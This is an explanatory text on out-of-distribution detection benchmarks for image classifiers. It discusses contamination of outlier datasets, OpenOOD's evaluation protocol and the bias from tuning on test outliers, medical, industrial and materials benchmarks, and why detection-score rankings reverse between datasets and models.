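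- **Excluded images.** Like *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, NINCO leaves out unclear pictures, so it gives no estimate of how a detector would do on them.
- **The ViT's suggestions.** If the ViT missed a known object, the person checking was more likely to miss it too. Any contamination left in NINCO may therefore consist mostly of objects that this ViT doesn't recognise. It would tend to flag those images, which would give it a slight advantage over a network that does recognise them.
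- **Outside sources.** Only one of the 64 classes, bagpipes, comes from ImageNet-21K. Yang and colleagues argue that the small number of images and the different sources may introduce a covariate shift that detectors could exploit.

Careful annotators also disagree about what an image shows. Of the 474 images that ReImageNet marked as showing no ImageNet class, the annotators for *Fi-ImageNet-1k* found a known class in 197. All 474 came from ImageNet and were unusually confusing, so the error rate in NINCO is probably much lower. Even so, one team's inspection doesn't guarantee that a dataset contains no known classes.

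### Scores before and after cleaning

Removing the known-class images from the older datasets lowers FPR@95 and often widens the gaps between methods. For the ViT on the Places sample, the Mahalanobis score was only slightly better than the MSP before cleaning, with an FPR@95 of 58.3% against 59.5%. After cleaning, the figures were 32.0% and 39.9%, so the gap grew from about one point to about eight. The network, scores and sample were otherwise the same, so only the removal of images can explain the change.

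In a broader test in 2026, Rozumnyi and colleagues compared EVA02-L's best FPR@95 on each of 11 full datasets with its best on the cleaned sample that Bitterwolf and colleagues had released from that dataset. The mean was 22.6% on the full datasets and 12.2% on the cleaned samples. The table shows eight of the 11 datasets, along with 0.95c, the value a perfect detector would get under the simple formula.

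| Outlier dataset | 0.95c | Full dataset | Cleaned sample | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 56.5% | 25.3% | 9.2% | 153 |
| Species | 54.2% | 40.2% | 15.1% | 172 |
| SSB-easy | 50.7% | 30.0% | 7.3% | 151 |
| SSB-hard | 39.5% | 33.1% | 24.0% | 208 |
| IN1k-OOD | 30.5% | 48.2% | 35.7% | 235 |
| Textures | 24.3% | 21.2% | 9.7% | 288 |
| OpenImage-O | 4.7% | 5.8% | 4.3% | 368 |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.4% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 383 |

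Cleaning alone does not explain the fall of 10.4 points. Rozumnyi and colleagues chose the best of 21 scores separately for each figure, which introduces a selection bias that is larger on small samples. The cleaned samples are small, with the one for SSB-easy containing only 0.3% of the full dataset. The best score also changed on seven of the 11 datasets, so the figures before and after cleaning describe different detectors on those datasets. On SSB-hard, for example, the best score was ViM before cleaning and the energy score afterwards. Chance and selection could explain the small falls on OpenImage-O and the iNaturalist plants, but they are unlikely to explain the falls of 25.1 points on Species and 22.7 on SSB-easy.

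The second column shows that on nine of the 11 datasets, EVA02-L's FPR@95 on the full dataset is lower than a perfect detector's would be. On six of them, the difference exceeds the survey's margin of error. A detector has to flag many images of known classes to get such a low figure. On Places, the three percentages together imply that EVA02-L accepted only about a third of the images of known classes, ignoring the undecided images and the change of score.

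One possible reason is that EVA02-L was trained on ImageNet-21K before ImageNet-1K. It may have learned to distinguish "organ pipe" from "organ", so it may flag an organ pipe as out-of-distribution even though a person would call it an organ. This can't explain the result on Places, which doesn't come from ImageNet-21K. The known objects in Places may be too small in the picture, or the scenes may look too different from ImageNet's photographs. A lower FPR@95 on a contaminated dataset isn't always better, since a detector can achieve it by rejecting known classes.

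This also rules out an easy correction. Solving the simple formula for t would seem to recover the true FPR@95 from any published figure:

t = (FPR@95 − 0.95c) / (1 − c).

For EVA02-L on Places, this gives −77%. The correction needs a, the detector's acceptance rate on the known-class images. To measure a, someone has to identify those images, and they could then remove them instead of applying the correction.

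### Contaminated datasets in OpenOOD

SSB-hard and Textures remain in OpenOOD v1.5, and Rozumnyi and colleagues still listed SSB and Textures among OpenOOD's datasets in September 2026. The benchmark averages its near-OOD results over SSB-hard and NINCO, so half of an ImageNet detector's near-OOD score comes from SSB-hard, where about two in five images show a known class.

OpenOOD's averages use AUROC, which contamination also affects. If the known-class images score just like ordinary ID images, a random ID image outscores each of them half the time, and an otherwise perfect detector gets an AUROC of 1 − c/2, where c is the fraction of outlier images that show known classes. This gives 79% on SSB-hard and 87% on Textures. EVA02-L's best results are higher, at 92.7% and 94.1%, so again detectors must be giving many of the known-class images lower scores than ordinary ID images.

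For anyone using the older datasets, Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend also reporting results on their cleaned samples, which contain 2,715 images in total. These samples are large enough to reveal a distortion like the one on Species, but too small to rank detectors that perform similarly. For example, an FPR@95 of 24% measured on the 208 clean images from SSB-hard has a standard error of about three percentage points.

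## What does OpenOOD standardise?

OpenOOD is a code library and a collection of test datasets. It fixes the datasets, the classifiers and the tuning rules, so a difference between two results is more likely to come from the detection scores.

Before OpenOOD, authors mostly chose their own outliers. Zhang and colleagues examined the datasets used in more than 100 recent papers from leading machine-learning conferences and found no consistent pairing of outliers with known classes. Several papers used the resized images whose artefacts make detection trivial.

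This freedom can make a method look better than it is. Yang and colleagues, who built the first version of OpenOOD, point out that some papers reported results only on datasets where their method did well. Some benchmarks had also become too easy, with scores above 99%. Even papers that used the same benchmark sometimes prepared the images differently.

Researchers in open-set recognition and OOD detection were also working on nearly the same problem with different tests. In open-set recognition, they usually train on some classes of a dataset and treat the rest as unknown, for instance training on six CIFAR-10 classes and holding out the other four. In OOD detection, they train on all the classes and take outliers from other datasets. Researchers rarely compared methods from both fields in the same experiment.

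### From version 1 to version 1.5

Yang and colleagues released the first OpenOOD code in April 2022 and published version 1 that autumn. That version had nine benchmarks: four for OOD detection, four for open-set recognition and one for finding defects in manufactured products. It also included 35 methods from these and related fields.

In version 1 of OpenOOD, the outlier images supplied for training shared some classes with the test outliers, so a method trained on them could simply learn to recognise the test classes. Version 1's results also came from a single training run. Version 1.5, released in June 2023, fixed both problems, added large ImageNet experiments and opened a public leaderboard. Zhang and colleagues published their paper in a journal in October 2024.

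OpenOOD v1.5 was still the latest release in June 2026, according to the code repository of Yang and colleagues. The code now includes more than 60 methods, up from 40 in the v1.5 paper. The leaderboard page, OpenOOD's *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), has six tables, and its only news item is the June 2023 launch. Zhang and colleagues planned a version 2 that would cover object detection, image segmentation and language, but the repository contained nothing on it except a hidden call for collaborators.

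Researchers still use OpenOOD v1.5. For example, *Mining the Shadows* (Denipitiyage, Menon and colleagues, November 2026) used v1.5's trained networks and validation images to test a new way of training classifiers.

### The v1.5 protocol

The four standard benchmarks have different known classes, and each has its own near and far test outliers. The table shows the other parts of the protocol.

| Known classes | Classifier | Training runs | Outliers for tuning | Outliers for training |
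|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 3 | 1,000 TinyImageNet images from 20 classes | 597 ImageNet classes |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 3 | The same | The same |
| ImageNet-200 | ResNet-18 | 3 | 1,763 OpenImage-O images | The 800 other ImageNet-1K classes |
| ImageNet-1K | ResNet-50, ViT and Swin Transformer | 1 | The same 1,763 images | None |

The last column matters only for methods that retrain the network. For a post-hoc score, a test has four steps:

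1. Take the benchmark's trained classifier. For ImageNet-1K, this is a publicly available network that others have already trained.
2. If the score has adjustable settings, try each value on a list. Keep the one with the highest AUROC for separating ID validation images from the outliers reserved for tuning.
3. Fix the settings, score the test images and calculate the AUROC for each outlier dataset. Average these figures over the near group and over the far group.
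4. Repeat for the other two training runs, where they exist, and report the mean and standard deviation.

OpenOOD takes its ID validation images from the usual test sets. It uses 1,000 of the 10,000 test images from each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 5,000 of the 50,000 from ImageNet-1K. Zhang and colleagues left the ImageNet-1K training set untouched so that people could test any existing network without retraining it.

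OpenOOD also uses separate outlier classes for training, tuning and testing. To build the training outliers for CIFAR, for example, its developers started with the 800 ImageNet-1K classes that are absent from TinyImageNet, one of the test datasets. They then removed 203 classes related to CIFAR's own, which left 597. They supplied no training outliers for ImageNet-1K because they found it hard to collect images that didn't overlap with the test outliers.

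OpenOOD leaves some choices to the user. The code's automatic search for settings is off by default, so two people can run the same score on the same benchmark and get different results. Denipitiyage and colleagues used OpenOOD's validation images but chose the settings with the best FPR@95 instead of the best AUROC.

OpenOOD doesn't settle the meaning of FPR@95 either. Version 1 counts ID images as positive, whereas v1.5 counts OOD images as positive. Denipitiyage and colleagues follow the OpenOOD protocol but define FPR@95 as the share of outliers accepted. Yet they write in their introduction that even the best detectors on OpenOOD flag about 30% of inliers, which would be FPR@95 with OOD images as positive.

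### Why tuning on the test outliers inflates results

Suppose a score has one adjustable setting, such as the level at which ReAct caps the features, and a researcher tries two values on two outlier datasets. These AUROCs are invented:

| Setting | Textures | Scenes | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low cap | 95% | 75% | 85% |
| High cap | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| Best cap for each dataset | 95% | 90% | 92.5% |

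Researchers who tune the cap separately for each test dataset can report 92.5%, but a user has to pick one cap before any outliers arrive and will get 85% on this mixture with either cap.

The same argument holds in general. Let Aⱼ(θ) be the AUROC on outlier dataset j with setting θ, let J be the number of datasets, and let θᵥ be a setting chosen on other outliers. Then

(1/J) Σⱼ max_θ Aⱼ(θ) ≥ max_θ (1/J) Σⱼ Aⱼ(θ) ≥ (1/J) Σⱼ Aⱼ(θᵥ).

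The left side is the result of tuning on each test dataset separately. The middle is the result of choosing one common setting after looking at all the test datasets. Both are at least as high as the right side, which is the result a user would get by tuning on different outliers. With a limited number of test images, part of the gap is luck, since some settings will happen to suit those images.

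Tuning on the test outliers also distorts comparisons, because it can improve scores with more settings by more, and it can't improve the MSP, which has none. Zhang and colleagues list the original ODIN and Mahalanobis papers among those that tuned on test images. Some of the large improvements over the MSP in those papers may therefore come from the tuning.

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) had already proposed a remedy, OD-test, in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*. It uses three datasets: one of known classes, one of outliers for tuning and a different one of outliers for testing. The detector's settings and threshold must be chosen with the first two. Shafaei and colleagues repeat the test with every compatible combination of datasets, 308 for each method, and average the accuracy.

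To show why the third dataset matters, they trained an ordinary network to separate the known images from the tuning outliers. It recognised other outliers from the same dataset almost perfectly, but on outliers from a dataset it hadn't seen, its average accuracy fell to 68%, where guessing gives 50%. The network had learned what one outlier dataset looked like, which helped little with outliers from another.

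The post-hoc scores in their experiments have far fewer adjustable parameters than a whole network, so they had less room to overfit. ODIN did best on the larger and more varied images, but its average accuracy was still below 80%.

OD-test is stricter than OpenOOD in two ways. It applies the threshold chosen on the tuning outliers to new outliers, whereas OpenOOD's main results use AUROC, which needs no threshold. It also rotates the tuning outliers, so the result doesn't depend on one choice of them. *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* (2019) adopted this rotation to compare its own method with the MSP, ODIN and Mahalanobis scores, training five networks for each case. However, OD-test requires more computation. Shafaei and colleagues ran more than 10,000 experiments, while OpenOOD needs only one search per network.

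### Different classes, similar images

OpenOOD's tuning outliers have different classes from its test outliers, but the images can still look alike. For CIFAR, the tuning outliers come from TinyImageNet, and so does one of the two near-OOD test datasets. For ImageNet, they come from OpenImage-O, which is also one of the three far-OOD test datasets. A setting that suits how TinyImageNet's photographs were taken and shrunk will probably suit the test images from TinyImageNet too.

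Zhang and colleagues' results for Outlier Exposure suggest how much such a resemblance can help. This method trains the network on outlier images, here from the 597 ImageNet classes, so it isn't post-hoc. Compared with the MSP on an ordinary CIFAR-100 network, it raised the AUROC by 8.0 points on near-OOD images (to 88.3%) but by only 3.7 points on far-OOD images (to 81.4%). Zhang and colleagues attribute the near-OOD result to the training outliers' similarity to TinyImageNet. Tuning one or two settings should have a much weaker effect than training a network, but the bias is in the same direction.

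Scores that combine several layers of a network are more sensitive to the choice of dataset. In the layer-weighting experiment by Krumpl and colleagues, shallow layers got the most weight for some medical images, intermediate layers for others, and deep layers for ImageNet.

Their own method, PRISM, avoids this by estimating everything from ID images and using the same default configuration for every benchmark. It therefore needs no outliers for tuning, but its results could still be biased, because its designers may have chosen the default after seeing how the alternatives did on public benchmarks.

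### Public test images and copied results

OpenOOD's evaluator downloads the test images automatically. This makes results easy to reproduce, but it also lets researchers check their test results as often as they like while designing a method. The validation images prevent tuning on the test set only for the settings that the automatic search covers. A researcher who tries ten formulas and publishes the one with the best test AUROC has tuned on the test outliers, even if each formula's settings came from the validation set.

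Krumpl and colleagues suspect that many methods have adapted to CIFAR and ImageNet in this way, because methods that do well there often do much worse on medical and industrial images. This is weak evidence of overfitting, since medical images differ from everyday photographs and that could also explain the drop. A better test would be to collect new outliers in the same way as the old ones and check whether the published rankings hold.

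A shared benchmark also makes it tempting to copy baseline results instead of rerunning the baselines. *RankOOD*'s AUROC for MSP on CIFAR-10, for example, exactly matches the near-OOD figure in the v1.5 paper, including its ± value. *RankOOD* may have copied the number or recomputed it from OpenOOD's networks. The difference hardly matters here, since a copied result is as good as a new one if the networks, test images and settings are all the same.

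Denipitiyage and colleagues list CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200 as the near-OOD outliers for CIFAR-10, whereas OpenOOD uses CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. This may be a slip, since TinyImageNet also has 200 classes. But if they used different images, their results aren't comparable with OpenOOD's published baselines.

Small differences in a baseline can matter too. Denipitiyage and colleagues report two near-OOD FPR@95 figures for ordinary training on CIFAR-100 with the same detection score, 54.7% in one table and 54.0% in another. Their new training method gets 53.1% in both, so its advantage is 1.6 points in the first table and 0.9 in the second.

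Copied averages also can't be used for a paired comparison, which needs the result for each network or each image. OpenOOD's networks are public, so anyone proposing a new post-hoc score can get these results by rerunning the old scores on them. Version 1.5 fixed some errors in the earlier code, so rerunning the scores also avoids copying results affected by those errors.

### How pytorch-ood differs

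The library pytorch-ood also lets researchers run many detectors with the same code. Zhang and colleagues compared it with OpenOOD as of May 2023, when pytorch-ood had 19 methods and OpenOOD had 40. They objected to some of pytorch-ood's datasets, including ImageNet-O, and to its treatment of altered images from known classes, such as drawings or blurred photographs. Detectors scored higher in pytorch-ood's tests if they flagged these images, while OpenOOD treats them as ID.

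This is a competitor's account, and the number of methods will have changed. The objection to ImageNet-O is sound, because the way its images were chosen puts the MSP at a disadvantage against other scores on a ResNet-50. The libraries' disagreement about altered images comes down to what a detector is for, so neither is simply wrong. Because of this disagreement, an average over all of one library's outlier datasets can't be compared with an average from the other.

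### Medical images

OpenOOD's main benchmarks contain everyday photographs. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) extends OpenOOD's code and general approach to cover medicine, with three benchmarks built from 14 datasets and results for 24 post-hoc methods.

| Known data | What the classifier decides | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIDOG: slides of tumour tissue | Whether a cell is dividing, only looks like it, or neither | Other cancer types, some from dogs | Cervical and breast cells prepared with other stains |
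| PhaKIR: video of gallbladder surgery | Which instrument is visible, if any | Different instruments, some in other operations | Bowel polyps and cataract surgery |
| OASIS-3: MRI scans of the brain | Healthy or Alzheimer's disease | Strokes, brain tumours and CT scans | Scans of the heart and abdomen |

OpenOOD's definitions don't fit the CT scans well. The scans come from the same group of people as the MRI scans and have the same two labels, so under OpenOOD's rules they would count as altered images of known classes. But CT shows brain tissue shrinkage less clearly, and a classifier trained on MRI can't be expected to classify CT scans correctly. Gutbrod and colleagues therefore count a dataset as near-OOD if the change is large enough to make the classifier unreliable, even when the labels stay the same.

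Each benchmark also has a set of milder changes, such as a different scanner or surgical smoke in front of the camera. Gutbrod and colleagues argue that detectors should be tested on these separately, because a hospital may need to know that its scanner has changed.

Gutbrod and colleagues use a looser tuning rule than OpenOOD. They split every OOD dataset into validation and test parts, so a detector's settings are chosen on images from the same datasets used to test it. The results are therefore most relevant to a hospital that already has examples of the outliers it expects. Even with this tuning, the best methods on everyday photographs were often not the best on medical images, and they advise against choosing a medical detector from the natural-image rankings.

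### Industrial images

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) instead took their own photographs for *ICONIC-444*. They dropped small objects, mostly foods such as grains, nuts and beans, through a prototype sorting machine and photographed each one in mid-air against a blue background. The dataset contains 3.1 million images in 444 classes.

This gave them much better control over ID contamination than searching through existing photographs could. They bought pure batches of each material, ran one class at a time and cleaned the machine between runs. They then trained classifiers on part of the data to flag suspicious images in the rest, and people inspected the flagged images. Each picture contains one falling object, so background objects, the main source of contamination in Textures, can hardly occur.

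The dataset has four tasks, each with a different set of known classes: 7 of almonds, 12 of wheat, 29 of kernels or 324 of assorted foods. The remaining food classes are near-OOD, and 51 non-food classes, including glass and stones, are far-OOD. All of these pictures were taken with the same camera, so a detector can't separate them by image source. A further group contains photographs from public datasets such as ImageNet, which look nothing like these pictures, and another contains synthetic images.

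The near group is broad. For the wheat task, it includes both other grains and sweets, so an average over the group may hide poor results on the closest lookalikes. For tuning, Krumpl and colleagues set aside six other classes. The dataset has 57 non-food classes and the far group uses 51, so these six appear to be the rest. If so, a score must handle near outliers of a kind it wasn't tuned on, which makes the test harder and more realistic than OpenOOD's.

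They tested 22 post-hoc methods and concluded that reliable detection remains unsolved, even for outliers that look very different from the known classes.

### Predicting a number instead of a class

Some networks predict a quantity and have no classes at all. Zhang and colleagues made a small attempt at this with a network that estimates a person's age from a photograph. It assigns a probability to every age from 0 to 100 and averages them, so scores that need logits still work. The outliers were pictures of textures and places, and these are the AUROCs:

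| Outliers | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 58.4% | 59.6% | 45.3% |
| Places | 39.7% | 41.5% | 63.7% |

No score beats guessing on both datasets. Zhang and colleagues emphasise that each dataset has at least one score that beats guessing, but choosing the best score for each dataset would again be tuning on the test outliers.

*MOOD* (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, November 2026) reports a far larger test. The networks it tests predict properties of materials, such as stiffness or refractive index, from the arrangement of the atoms. These networks have no class probabilities, so the MSP and energy scores don't apply. The benchmark instead uses scores based on the penultimate features, and only the feature half of ViM.

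Yu and colleagues created outliers by dividing each dataset in two by a chemical or structural rule, such as whether a material is an oxide or has cubic crystals. They treated the larger group as ID and the smaller one as OOD. Five prediction tasks, four network designs and 15 rules give 300 combinations, and they kept the 264 with enough outliers. They trained each network three times.

None of the 15 unsupervised detectors did much better than guessing. The best, which measures the angle between a material's features and those of its nearest training example, had a mean AUROC of 0.531 and exceeded 0.55 in only 13.5% of the combinations.

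The detectors' formulas are only part of the problem. In most combinations, the features also seem to contain little information about the rule that defined the outliers. Yu and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the same features, using labels that showed which materials were OOD. Even with these labels, which no real detector would have, the better classifier reached a mean AUROC of only 0.543.

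In a few combinations the labelled classifiers were almost perfect, so some features contain information that a better detector could use. In two of the five tasks, Yu and colleagues find that the detectors, on average, miss a substantial part of this information. But neither task meets their criterion when they compare the labelled classifier with the best detector instead of the average one.

A low AUROC may also matter less here than it would for a classifier. A classifier always mislabels an image from an unknown class, but a network that has never seen an oxide may still predict its stiffness well. The networks made larger errors on the OOD materials than on familiar ones in only 153 of the 264 combinations. In the other 111, flagging the OOD materials wouldn't have prevented worse predictions. Where the errors were larger, detectors based on distance or density tended to do better as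 the gap in error widened.

Yu and colleagues therefore also checked whether the detectors could find the worst predictions, regardless of the material's group. Rejecting the materials with the most unusual scores removed large errors somewhat more often than rejecting materials at random. Depending on the detector, it achieved 14% to 37% of the improvement possible with perfect knowledge of the errors.

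## Why do rankings change between datasets?

Rankings change because each score uses only part of the information in the network, and the part that distinguishes the outliers varies between datasets. This happens even under standardised test conditions. Tajwar and colleagues tested four scores on the same ResNet-34 networks with 16 dataset pairings, made from three ID datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN) and seven sources of outliers. When they used no outliers for tuning, no score beat any other on all 16 pairings.

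The four scores were the MSP, ODIN, the Mahalanobis score and POD, the paper's own method. For each class, POD averages the squared distances between the new image's features and those of 20 training images. It uses the smallest of these averages as the score. The table shows the number of pairings, out of 16, on which the first score had the higher AUROC.

| Comparison | Full training data | A tenth of the data | Full data, tuned on outliers | A tenth, tuned on outliers |
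|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN beats MSP | 14 | 13 | 14 | 16 |
| Mahalanobis beats MSP | 14 | 7 | 14 | 10 |
| Mahalanobis beats ODIN | 12 | 3 | 11 | 6 |
| POD beats ODIN | 12 | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| POD beats Mahalanobis | 4 | 10 | 3 | 6 |

With full training data and no tuning, Mahalanobis beats ODIN in 12 pairings, but seven of those wins are by less than one point of AUROC. Six of the 12 come from the resized copies of TinyImageNet and LSUN, whose artefacts make them poor test data. Without those pairings, Mahalanobis leads by only six wins to four. Some reversals are large, however. On networks trained on CIFAR-100, Mahalanobis is 3.2 points behind ODIN with CIFAR-10 as the outliers (75.3% against 78.5%) but 6.9 points ahead with SVHN (88.1% against 81.2%).

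### Less training data and tuning on outliers

With a tenth of the training data, ODIN overtakes Mahalanobis on most pairings. Tajwar and colleagues attribute this to the covariance matrix, which takes a lot of data to estimate. For 512 features, the matrix has 131,328 distinct entries, and a tenth of CIFAR-10's training set is only 5,000 images.

That is probably only part of the reason, because POD uses no covariance matrix, yet its wins over ODIN also fell from 12 to 3. The networks' accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 79% to 37%, so distances between their features may have become less informative for any score.

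In their tuned experiments, Tajwar and colleagues used the best ODIN and Mahalanobis settings for each test pairing. For CIFAR-10 with a tenth of the data and SVHN as the outliers, this tuning raised ODIN's AUROC from 55.5% to 93.5%. However, a user could get that benefit only by knowing the outliers in advance.

Tuned ODIN's 16 wins over the MSP are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the settings tried for ODIN include a temperature of 1 with no perturbation, which makes it identical to the MSP. When the best setting is chosen on the test data, ODIN should therefore never do worse than the MSP. It still lost two pairings with full data, which suggests some inconsistency in how the two scores were run. Tuning didn't produce a consistent winner between ODIN and Mahalanobis, and their order still reversed when the training data shrank.

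### How outliers fool confidence and distance

Tajwar and colleagues use two small artificial datasets to show how rankings can reverse between datasets. Each dataset has two known classes of points in a plane. A linear classifier and a distance-based classifier both separate these classes perfectly.

With two classes, the MSP depends only on the difference d between the two logits:

MSP = 1 / (1 + exp(−|d|)).

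In a linear classifier, |d| is proportional to a point's distance from the class boundary. A point far from the boundary therefore gets a very high MSP, even if no training point is near it.

In the first dataset, the known classes are clusters around (−10, −10) and (−2, −2), and the outliers lie around (6.5, 6.5). If the boundary runs midway between the known clusters, each cluster is about 5.7 units from it and the outliers are about 17.7 units from it. Every outlier gets a higher MSP than every known point, so the MSP has an AUROC of 0%. Scoring points by their distance to the nearest training point gives an AUROC of 100%, because the outliers are about 12 units from the nearest known cluster.

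The second dataset reverses the result. One known class has nine points on a ring around (−5, −5) and six stray points near (−0.8, −0.8). The other class lies on a ring around (8, 8), and the outliers lie near (0, 0). The outliers are closest to the decision boundary, so the MSP separates them perfectly. But they are about 1.1 units from the stray points, while neighbouring points on the first ring are 1.7 units apart. Many outliers are therefore closer to a training point than members of the known classes are, so the nearest-point distance has an AUROC of 32.5%.

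This failure is specific to the nearest-point distance. POD's rule, which averages the distances within each class, reduces the influence of the stray points and reaches 100% on the second dataset. It would also reach 100% on the first, where the outliers are far from both classes. So the two examples show that each of these scores can fail, but they don't rule out a score that handles both datasets.

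On real images, the better way of measuring distance depends on the out-of-distribution dataset. With a tenth of the CIFAR-10 data, averaging within classes gives a higher AUROC than using the nearest training image on SVHN (76.2% against 71.0%) but a lower one on TinyImageNet (73.0% against 76.2%).

### Reversals in OpenOOD

The results of Zhang and colleagues for OpenOOD v1.5 contain a larger reversal, between the nearest-neighbour score and ASH. These are the AUROCs on near-OOD images:

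| Known classes | Classifier | Nearest neighbours | ASH |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 90.64% | 75.27% |
| ImageNet-200 | ResNet-18 | 81.57% | 82.38% |
| ImageNet-1K | ResNet-50 | 71.10% | 78.17% |

Nearest neighbours leads ASH by 15 points on CIFAR-10 but trails it by seven on ImageNet-1K. The classifier also changes from a ResNet-18 to a ResNet-50, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data. ASH also leads slightly on ImageNet-200, where the classifier is still a ResNet-18, so the reversal doesn't require the larger network. But the weights differ between all three datasets, because an ordinary classifier has to be retrained for each new set of classes.

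The effect of the outliers is easier to isolate, because the network and the ID images can stay the same. On the ImageNet-1K ResNet-50, the MSP beats nearest neighbours on near-OOD images (76.02% against 71.10%) but loses on far-OOD images (85.23% against 90.18%). *RankOOD* lists results for ImageNet-200 that show a similar pattern in single datasets. The MSP beats ODIN on both near-OOD datasets, including SSB-hard (80.38% against 77.19%), but ODIN wins on all three far-OOD datasets, including iNaturalist (94.37% against 92.80%). These gaps are several times larger than the variation between training runs.

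Zhang and colleagues attribute the lack of a single winner partly to inconsistent evaluation in earlier work. Inconsistent tests could explain why researchers developed methods that suit different datasets. But the rankings also reverse within OpenOOD's own standardised tests, so inconsistent evaluation can't be the whole explanation.

### Medical images

In the medical tests by Gutbrod and colleagues, the Mahalanobis score has an average near-OOD AUROC of 78.6%, compared with 53.2% for the MSP. On OpenOOD's ImageNet-1K benchmark, the MSP does better, with 76.0% compared with 55.4% for the Mahalanobis score. Feature-based scores generally do better on the medical images, and logit-based scores do better on ImageNet.

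One of their datasets shows why the MSP can fail so badly. A classifier trained on instruments from gallbladder surgery often labelled the robotic instruments in another dataset "grasper". When it predicted "grasper", its average top probability was 79% on known images but 94% on the robotic instruments. As in the first artificial dataset, the classifier was more confident on the outliers than on the known classes. Scores based on its outputs had an average AUROC of 33.7% on this dataset, which is worse than guessing.

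The version of Mahalanobis that combines several layers changes position even more. It ranks first on the medical near-OOD images, with an average AUROC of 96.1%, but reaches only 49.7% on ImageNet-1K's near-OOD images. The early layers it uses respond to simple features such as edges and colours, which often change with the equipment. It almost perfectly detected one set of tumour cells from a different species, scanner and institution, but did much worse on a different human cancer photographed with the same scanner at the same institution as the known images. Part of its success also comes from tuning its layer weights on examples from the same near-OOD datasets.

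Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that feature-based scores do better on medical images because these images vary less and have fewer classes, which may make the features of each class more compact. They leave this explanation to future research. Their datasets differ from ImageNet in many other ways, so the comparison alone can't confirm it.

### Changing the classes without retraining

A vision-language model can classify new sets of classes without retraining, so researchers can change the ID dataset while keeping the network fixed. CLIP, the best-known example, was trained to match images with text. It classifies a photograph by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picking the closest. The similarities between the image and the phrases serve as its logits.

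*Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo et al., 2026) tested seven scores on one CLIP model with 17 ID datasets. Four were the MSP, maximum logit, energy and Mahalanobis scores, and the other three were designed for vision-language models. MCM is a version of the MSP with much flatter probabilities, and GL-MCM adds information from parts of the image. NegLabel compares the image with the class names and thousands of other words from WordNet. The table shows FPR@95 for five of the scores.

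| Known classes | MCM | Maximum logit | Energy | Mahalanobis | NegLabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 61% | 75% | 97% | 96% | 47% |
| CUB-200 (bird species) | 23% | 2% | 21% | 2% | 2% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 98% | 61% | 22% | 0% | 38% |
| CIFAR-100 | 83% | 65% | 78% | 39% | 89% |
| MNIST | 32% | 24% | 33% | 0% | 70% |

Of the seven scores, NegLabel ranks best on ImageNet-1K but worst on CIFAR-100, where Mahalanobis ranks best. On ImageNet-1K, Mahalanobis accepts 96% of the outliers as in-distribution. Each of the seven scores exceeds 80% on at least one in-distribution dataset.

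That last result depends partly on the choice of outliers. For most of the ID datasets, De la Jara and colleagues used a shared pool of outliers originally chosen for ImageNet, and they didn't remove images of the known classes from it. ImageNet-1K, ImageNet-200, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and MNIST instead keep the outliers that OpenOOD assigns to them. On these five, the maximum logit never exceeds 75% and GL-MCM never exceeds 68%. The maximum logit exceeds 80% only on clip art, paintings, sketches and infographics, whose everyday categories may overlap with the outliers. The low figures can also mislead, because a detector that rejects photographs when the known images are satellite pictures may be responding to the type of image rather than its class.

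The reversals don't depend on the shared pool, since NegLabel and Mahalanobis swap places between ImageNet-1K and CIFAR-100 with OpenOOD's own outliers. *SABRE* (Wisell and Sekeh, 2026) found a similar reversal with one fixed CLIP model. For 100 ImageNet classes with iNaturalist as the outliers, MCM had an AUROC of 97.7% and Mahalanobis 93.1%. For types of bowel tissue, MCM fell to 31.2% and Mahalanobis to 79.6%.

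### Changing only the model

De la Jara and colleagues also kept the datasets fixed and replaced CLIP with two other vision-language models, SigLIP2 and PE-Core. This comparison covers five of the scores, leaving out Mahalanobis and NegLabel, in 13 settings. Twelve settings are single datasets, and the other is the average over the six image styles of a thirteenth dataset, DomainNet. The best score changed with the model in 7 of the 13 settings.

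On Caltech-101, a dataset of everyday objects, the MSP has a lower FPR@95 than the maximum logit with CLIP (32.6% versus 45.5%) but a higher one with PE-Core (32.5% versus 12.4%). In 33 of the 39 combinations of model and setting, the leading score had a probability above 95% of actually being the best, so random variation in the images is unlikely to explain most of the changes in ranking.

Two of the seven changes involve GL-MCM, which gets its information about image parts in a different form from each model. Among the other four scores, the winner changed in 5 of the 13 settings. In the remaining eight, the same score won with all three models.

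### Level and sharpness

De la Jara and colleagues attribute many of these reversals to two properties of the logits, level and sharpness. Level is the largest logit, which measures how well the image matches its best class. Sharpness is the largest logit minus the average logit, which measures how far the best match stands out from the others. Three invented sets of logits show how scores respond to the two properties.

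| Logits | Level | Sharpness | MSP | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 3, 1) | 5 | 2 | 0.867 | 5.14 |
| (2, 0, −2) | 2 | 2 | 0.867 | 2.14 |
| (5, 4, 3) | 5 | 1 | 0.665 | 5.41 |

Suppose every ID image has the logits (5, 3, 1). If every outlier has (2, 0, −2), the maximum logit separates the two groups perfectly, while the MSP is the same for every image and has an AUROC of 50%. If every outlier has (5, 4, 3) instead, the MSP separates the groups perfectly, while the maximum logit is the same for every image. The energy score does worse than guessing on this second set of outliers because it ranks all of them above every ID image.

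In the CLIP results, bird species resemble the first case. Known birds match the bird names much better in absolute terms than the outliers do, so the maximum logit accepts only 2% of outliers, compared with 23% for MCM. ImageNet-1K is closer to the second case. A known image typically matches one of the 1,000 class names much better than the rest, while outliers have no such clear match, which favours MCM. The maximum logit also fell further behind MCM as De la Jara and colleagues increased the number of ImageNet classes.

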